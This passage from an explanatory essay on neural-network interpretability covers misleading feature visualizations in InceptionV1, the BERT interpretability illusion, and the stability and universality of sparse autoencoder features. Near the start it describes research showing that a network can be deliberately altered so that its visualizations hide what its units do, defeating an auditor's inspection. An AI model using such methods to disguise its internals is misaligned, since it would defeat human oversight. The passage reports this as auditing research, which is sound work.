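| Optimized image with traces of both | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, adding more feathers changes nothing, while making the image more like a donut raises A, so the optimization produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

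A second method, which needs no classifier, adds components that stay inactive for every natural image but respond to the much higher activations that optimization reaches. In a ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

These two results concern deliberately altered networks, and there is no reason to think anyone altered InceptionV1 before the Circuits researchers studied it. The results matter for an auditor who receives a network from someone with a motive to hide something. They also prove that an optimized image does not always show what a unit responds to in photographs.

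### Optimized images in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar mismatch in the unaltered InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer, because each of these has a known category. If the optimized image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same neurons along the way as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured how similar two sets of activations were and rescaled the result:

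score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_opt is the similarity between the optimized image and photographs of its category, s_same the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and s_diff the similarity between photographs of different categories. For an image optimized to show a cat, a score of 1 means that it is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than a photograph of an airplane is.

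The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network, then rose. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

The conclusion is convincing for the visualizations tested, but the measure compares all the neurons in a layer, including many that may have little influence on the unit being visualized. An optimized image has strange colors and repeated fragments, which would change many activations even if the neurons that matter most to the "cat" unit responded normally.

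The tests of category units did not cover visualizations of early neurons. One could test the visualization of curve neuron 379 by comparing how the mixed3a neurons with the largest weights to it respond to its optimized image and to photographs of curves. The attribution pictures from the 2020 study suggest that early curve detectors drive the neuron in photographs too, so its visualization would probably do better on this test than those of the category units did.

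### What the maximum of a function leaves out

The third part of *Don't trust your eyes* treats a unit as a function f that assigns a number to every image. An ideal feature visualization finds the images where f is highest and lowest. The paper analyzes mathematically how well someone who knows only those two images and their values can predict f for any other image.

A person can always guess halfway between the minimum and maximum of f and be off by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that f comes from a neural network trained in the usual way. They also prove that no method can guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether f is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

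Two very simple units show why. Let an image consist of two pixels, x and y, with values from 0 to 1:

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

Both functions have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their ideal visualizations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The same problem affects the first layer of InceptionV1. Without constraints on the optimization, the best image for a filter shows the sign of each of its 147 weights but not the size.

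The proof rules out a guarantee, but a visualization can still be informative in a typical case. The proof also applies only to someone who knows just the extremes of a neuron's response. The Circuits researchers could read every weight and usually had photographs as well, so it doesn't count against their detailed studies. But it shows that an optimized image alone can't establish what a neuron does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses, and other methods to confirm them.

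### The illusion created by top examples

Photographs can mislead in a different way, because the strongest examples can share an obvious theme that is not what the neuron responds to in general. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, a language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates, and among sentences from novels, they described characters handling objects such as documents and walkie-talkies. Anyone using only one of these sources would have found a clear meaning, but that meaning would have depended on the source.

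Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four sources of text.

One reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction often come from one cluster and share a theme, even if the direction doesn't represent that theme. Another is that each source covers only a small part of the language. Suppose a neuron responds at 0.9 to questions about songs and at 0.8 to sentences with dates. If one source contains only the song questions and the other only the sentences with dates, the neuron appears to have a single meaning in each.

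Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Their experiment used text, and they suggest repeating it with images. Interpretations of InceptionV1's neurons could plausibly depend on the dataset too, because the Circuits researchers mostly used ImageNet photographs, many of which show dogs. A neuron labeled as a fur detector might respond to grass or fabric in a collection without animals.

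Sampling the whole range of activations shows whether images that activate a neuron moderately share the theme of those that activate it most. This matters because moderate activations are much more common than the strongest ones. The theme largely continued for curve neuron 379, but not for the Africa neuron in CLIP. Sampling one dataset this way still can't reveal a neuron's response to a stimulus that the dataset lacks, so the two remedies complement each other.

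### The demand for falsifiable claims

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that such mistakes come from relying too much on intuition, because a striking picture makes people feel they understand whether or not it is accurate. They identify three assumptions that pictures of single neurons encourage: that the picture is representative of the neuron, that the neuron has a distinct role in the network, and that the neuron is representative of the network as a whole.

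An example from Ferenc Huszár shows how the first assumption can fail. In it, a neuron responds to television static, in which every pixel varies randomly around gray, and it responds more strongly to more probable images. The most probable image is uniform gray, because gray is the most likely value for each pixel. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values, and the chance that all of them are close to gray is practically zero. Optimization would therefore produce a gray square, which looks nothing like the static the neuron normally responds to.

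They recommend stating claims that an experiment could disprove, and use curve neurons as an example. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. A strong version predicts that silencing curve neurons will reduce accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis that the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, in which case removing those directions should reduce accuracy more.

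Nobody appears to have published this exact experiment for InceptionV1. The preliminary experiment that silenced the curve neurons measured only overall accuracy and didn't compare them with other directions. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that silencing a neuron in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn it.

They cite their own finding that networks can do without class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response differs between image categories. This finding is weak evidence about early vision, because a curve neuron responds to cups, clocks and wheels. It could be highly selective for curves but hardly selective for any category.

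The detailed Circuits studies make claims that are easier to falsify than the catalogue's. The claim that a neuron detects curves predicts how it will respond to drawn curves, straight lines and angles, and the researchers ran those tests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar judgment about the wider field, rating causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable, which is better than work that aims only to build intuition. It adds that a properly falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects from interventions and clear criteria for success. The curve studies do not clearly meet the first requirement, because the right unit for curves is disputed.

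### Visualizations as labels

The Circuits researchers anticipated some of this criticism. They write in the early-vision catalogue that a visualization does not capture everything a neuron does. They compare it to a variable name in a program, which is easier to remember than a number.

This is a fair reply to anyone who reads the catalogue as a list of proven functions. But it is in tension with the statement in "Zoom In" that optimized images and photographs are already strong evidence. A misleading name for an input can also make the account of a circuit wrong, even though the weights are exact.

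This is less of a problem in early vision, because researchers can tell what a first-layer filter does from its weights alone and use that knowledge to interpret the next layer. Published circuits of this kind support the interpretations of complex Gabor neurons, line detectors, small circle detectors, black-and-white detectors and object boundary detectors. Researchers have also tested curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors with drawn stimuli.

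The researchers say they consulted weights as well as feature visualizations and example images, so no family in the early-vision catalogue rests on the pictures alone. For several families, however, the published evidence appears to be little more than the pictures and a list of strong connections. These include many of the texture, hatch and multicolor neurons, the brightness gradients, the small-head detectors in mixed3b, and the neurons described as partway to animal body parts, which also lack a settled label.

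The evidence for most of the CLIP families also comes largely from pictures. The researchers also tested rendered words, but they didn't trace any circuits back to the pixels. The Donald Trump and East Africa neurons have better support because the researchers sorted images from across their activation ranges. For a typical art-style or holiday neuron, the label describes what the images that activate it most strongly have in common, and the neuron's weaker responses remain largely unexamined.

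## Whether a feature catalogue can be complete, stable and shared across networks

In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues imagined that, if universality were true in its strongest sense, researchers could observe and catalogue a "periodic table of visual features" across many networks. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few networks of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

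The periodic table is useful because it has a place for every element, chemists who repeat an analysis find the same elements, and gold is the same in every sample. Its entries are also separate, with no element between hydrogen and helium. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar standard to networks. It calls a set of features canonical if the set is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into smaller ones.

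### Larger dictionaries and feature splitting

The early-vision catalogue covers all 1,056 neurons in its five layers, but it isn't a complete list of features, because Gorton's sparse autoencoders found curve features that no single neuron represents. A list of features found this way has no fixed length, since the designer chooses how many features a sparse autoencoder has. Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find all of a network's true features.

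Feature splitting is one reason to doubt this: a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, for example, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters. A larger SAE had three such features, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes text.

The narrower features may be real, but the sparsity penalty can also produce them. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary has six features and describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. The penalty favors the nine combined features, although they contain no additional information. With ten colors, ten shapes and ten textures, the two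 dictionaries would have 30 and 1,000 features.

However, a feature for a combination isn't always an artifact, since InceptionV1 has individual neurons for particular combinations of hue and orientation. To find out whether the network uses a combined SAE feature, researchers have to examine the feature's effect on later layers.

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to test whether a feature in a larger SAE adds new information or only divides existing information differently. They add the feature to a smaller SAE trained on the same layer. The reconstruction error falls if the smaller SAE lacked that information, and rises if it already represented it, because the information is then counted twice. Since testing every combination would take too long, they treated a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below a threshold, 0.7 for most of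 their experiments.

They applied this to the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and to two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. When they doubled the smallest GPT-2 dictionary to 1,536 features, 657 were new by this rule, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The other 879 mostly covered the same information as the original 768. A larger dictionary therefore adds features the smaller one missed and also divides up the information it already covered.

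None of the dictionaries was complete, because the reconstruction error never clearly stopped falling as they grew. Increasing the dictionary size 128-fold reduced the error from 2.72 to 1.14, and the last doubling still reduced it by 6%.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", which breaks down the dictionary directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. It described 49,152 directions with 2,304 features, using about four for each. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-SAE's features resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that many features in large dictionaries combine features from small ones.

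The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, though. A feature for Einstein can overlap with features for fame, science and Germany and still contain something that distinguishes him from Max Planck. The result shows that features in large dictionaries share parts, but not that those parts fully account for each feature.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Their experiments covered only two language models, so they don't show how quickly features in early vision split. There is reason to expect curve features to split, because an SAE can always divide a circle of orientations more finely.

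### Changing the seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs learned a unique set of features, changing the seed would make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their seed on the same activations in the same order.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs the features of two SAEs one to one and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They did this twice, once for the directions that detect each feature and once for the directions that reconstruct it. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space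 with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Features without a match could still have clear explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A clear explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same feature.

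Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty also agreed more than k-sparse (TopK) SAEs. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement between small SAEs trained on GPT-2 with such a penalty. Gorton's dictionaries for InceptionV1 were also small and used a penalty, so their agreement across seeds may be higher than 30%, but only a comparison across seeds could confirm this.

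A low match rate can mean that the second run missed a feature, or that it represented the same information with different directions. For example, two runs could each find three features that span the same three-dimensional space, even though no feature from one run matches a feature from the other.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) |
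| Feature 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) |

Both sets consist of perpendicular directions that span the whole space. But the highest cosine similarity between features from different sets is 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule the two runs share no features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found something similar in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features differed from run to run but spanned largely the same space.

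The unstable features also mattered less. They were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. To compensate for their rarity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less. Their 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. But their results show that two dictionaries can share most of what matters and still differ in many individual entries.

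### An attempt to stabilize the dictionary

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in vision models. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs, so identical dictionaries score 1. TopK SAEs scored 0.54 on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The researchers interpret a score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts survive a change of seed. However, the average would also be 0.54 if every feature had a match with a similarity of 0.54.

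An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including where the network's activations never go. The archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In the relaxed version, which also allows a small deviation, the dictionary is

D = W C + Λ

where C contains 32,000 typical activations, each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a correction of limited size. The table compares methods on DINOv2. Convex NMF is a variant of the factorization that the Circuits researchers used on high-low frequency detectors.

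| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is as stable as the older method and reconstructs the activations almost as well as the TopK SAE. Some of its stability could come from how the directions are initialized. In the published code outline, each direction starts at one of the typical activations in C, so runs that use the same C start with the same directions.

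Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a method could return the same wrong list every time. To check accuracy, the researchers made collages of known objects, such as different gems, and tested whether a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged 94% accuracy and the TopK SAE 81%. This is good evidence that the constraint helps find real features. But the researchers gave each method exactly as many features as there were objects, and nobody knows the right number for a trained network.

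### Matching neurons across networks

Even a perfectly stable dictionary would describe only one network. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) replaced the anecdotal evidence of "Zoom In" with an automatic search through eight networks, including image classifiers, CLIP and image generators.

The researchers produce 1,600 images with a generator and feed them to a network that recognizes images. For every pair of neurons, one from each network and from any layer, they calculate the correlation between activations across all positions in all images. Two neurons match only if each is among the other's five most correlated neurons. The researchers then combine matches that involve the same generator neuron, and group neurons that appear to represent the same concept.

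Matching neurons across networks typically produced about 50 shared concepts, including contours, shading, the color red, heads and hands. By adjusting a generator so that its matched neurons responded like those of a recognition network, the researchers could reproduce photographs more accurately and transfer the pose of a dog to a generated cat.

Fifty concepts are few compared with the thousands of neurons in each network, but this doesn't show what share of the neurons match, because one concept can include several neurons and the method can find only concepts that the generator also represents. As with the early comparisons of curve detectors, a high correlation doesn't prove that two neurons detect the same feature.

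Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured how the number of shared neurons changes with the size of the network. They used transformers and a stricter rule, under which each neuron must be the other's single closest partner. The number of matches followed

R = c · N^α

where N is the number of neurons, c is a constant and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Their vision models had from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. With α = 0.6, this 15-fold increase would produce about five times as many shared neurons, so the shared fraction would fall to about a third of its original value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, which shows that the matching rule alone doesn't produce the pattern.

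The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues explain both results by assuming that features vary greatly in importance. A network gives the most important features their own neurons and mixes the rest in ways that differ between networks. If so, a table of shared neurons would grow as networks got larger but cover a shrinking part of each one. The mixed features could still be the same in different networks, but researchers would have to look for them as directions.

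### One dictionary for several networks

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) looked for shared directions by training one dictionary on three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on captioned images) and ViT (a classifier trained on ImageNet). Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share the same list of 6,144 feature strengths. At each training step, the method picks one network at random, converts its activations into feature strengths and uses these to reconstruct the activations of all three. A feature therefore helps reconstruction most if it describes something that all three networks represent.

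To measure how evenly the networks use a feature, the researchers calculated

evenness = −(1 / log 3) Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is network i's share of all the times the feature is active. The score is 1 if the three shares are equal, 0.63 if two networks use the feature equally and the third never does, and 0 if only one network uses it. The scores had one peak at 1, with more than 1,000 features (about 16% of the dictionary), and another near 0.6.

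A feature that all three networks use equally can still respond to different images in each. A stricter measure is how often all three activate it at the same place in the same image. For roughly the hundred most important features, this happened in 50% to 80% of the cases in which a given network activated the feature. The overall figures were 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. DINOv2 also had features of its own, many related to perspective and depth.

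The method is designed to find shared features, so finding some is weak evidence for universality. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary SAE on each network and checked how many of the universal features matched one of its features with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In SigLIP 23% did, in DINOv2 26% and in ViT 38%, compared with none for random directions. These figures probably understate how much the networks have in common, because even two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network learn many different features. Measuring the match between two such SAEs in the same way would provide a useful baseline.

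Neither method shows whether low-level features match better than high-level ones. The 50 or so concepts in *Rosetta Neurons* come from all layers, while Thasarathan and colleagues used only the final layer of each network. In that layer, they found shared features for colors, crosses and curves as well as for dog faces and keypads. Some of the simple features responded to different scales in different networks, with DINOv2 responding to larger patterns. A direct test would compare match rates layer by layer in several networks of the same design. Gabor filters, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors recur across networks, so it is plausible that early layers would match better, but researchers looked for those families because they already knew them.

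### Continuous quantities in a discrete list

A catalogue has separate entries, but some quantities that networks represent are continuous. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, represents the number of characters so far in a line of text. The model needs this count to predict where lines of limited width will end, and it must keep track of the count itself because it receives text in chunks rather than individual characters.

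The researchers first found ten dictionary features that track the number of characters in the line. One is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters and another when it has about 45 to 65. For most character counts, two of the ten are active together. The researchers compare these features to InceptionV1's curve detectors, which divide up orientation in the same way.

The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. To test whether the model uses this curve, they replaced the activation for the true count with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model ended the line, even when they altered only those six dimensions. There is therefore causal evidence for this feature manifold, but not yet for the curve manifold in InceptionV1.

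To decide whether the next word fits, the model compares the count with the line width, both of which it represents as curves. If each quantity had ten features, describing this comparison in terms of features could take up to 100 connections. The geometric description is that parts of the model rotate one curve until it lines up with the other at a fixed distance. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the feature description a "complexity tax".

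However, dividing the curve into features isn't entirely arbitrary. The same family of features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some features split further by line width. In the debate about curve detectors, then, a fairly constant number of features doesn't rule out a continuous quantity behind them.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) questions whether a list is the right form for a feature catalogue, using a larger dictionary of 32,000 features for the vision model DINO. Different tasks relied on different groups of features. Finding the outlines of objects, for example, relied on features for boundaries, while judging depth relied on three families of visual cues. But SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few nearly independent directions, and DINO's activations didn't behave that way.

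The alternative it proposes treats an activation as a sum of mixtures, each with proportions that add up to 100%. If one mixture describes texture, a patch of an image might be 70% fur and 30% grass, and more fur would mean less grass. In an SAE, the two strengths could rise together. Under this proposal, a concept would correspond to a region instead of a direction. Different mixtures can also add up to the same activation, so a layer's activations alone might not determine the right list. The evidence for this is preliminary, and the same work treats its own dictionary only as a "working baseline".

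### Uses of an imperfect list

Several of these researchers still defend feature lists as practical tools. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete inventory of what the network uses. Color words are similarly useful for describing a shirt, even though the spectrum has no boundary between blue and green and languages divide it differently.

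The counting study supports this defense, though it is also some of the best evidence against discrete lists. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried to study the model without looking at its features, partly because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to measure from the features. The geometric description came later, took a lot of work, and was possible because a character count is easy to define. For a concept like a dog's face, it isn't obvious what curve or surface to look for.

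Imperfect lists have also led to successful predictions. The gaps between InceptionV1's curve neurons suggested where more curve features might be, and Gorton found features there. Dravid and colleagues used shared neurons in language models to select training text from one area of programming. A model that continued training on that text performed as well as one trained on correctly labeled text.

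A table of families could last longer than a table of individual features. If a larger dictionary splits a fur detector into three, all three still belong to the fur family. Gorton's automatic clustering in mixed3b also supports this approach, since it largely reproduced the hand-made families.

This defense works for uses that need only some of the features to be right, but not for proving that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of features could help check that "a model will never lie", which requires ruling out every relevant feature, including those that the dictionary missed or divided differently. Similarly, a catalogue can reveal harmful associations like those researchers found in some of CLIP's neurons, but an incomplete one can't show that there are no others.
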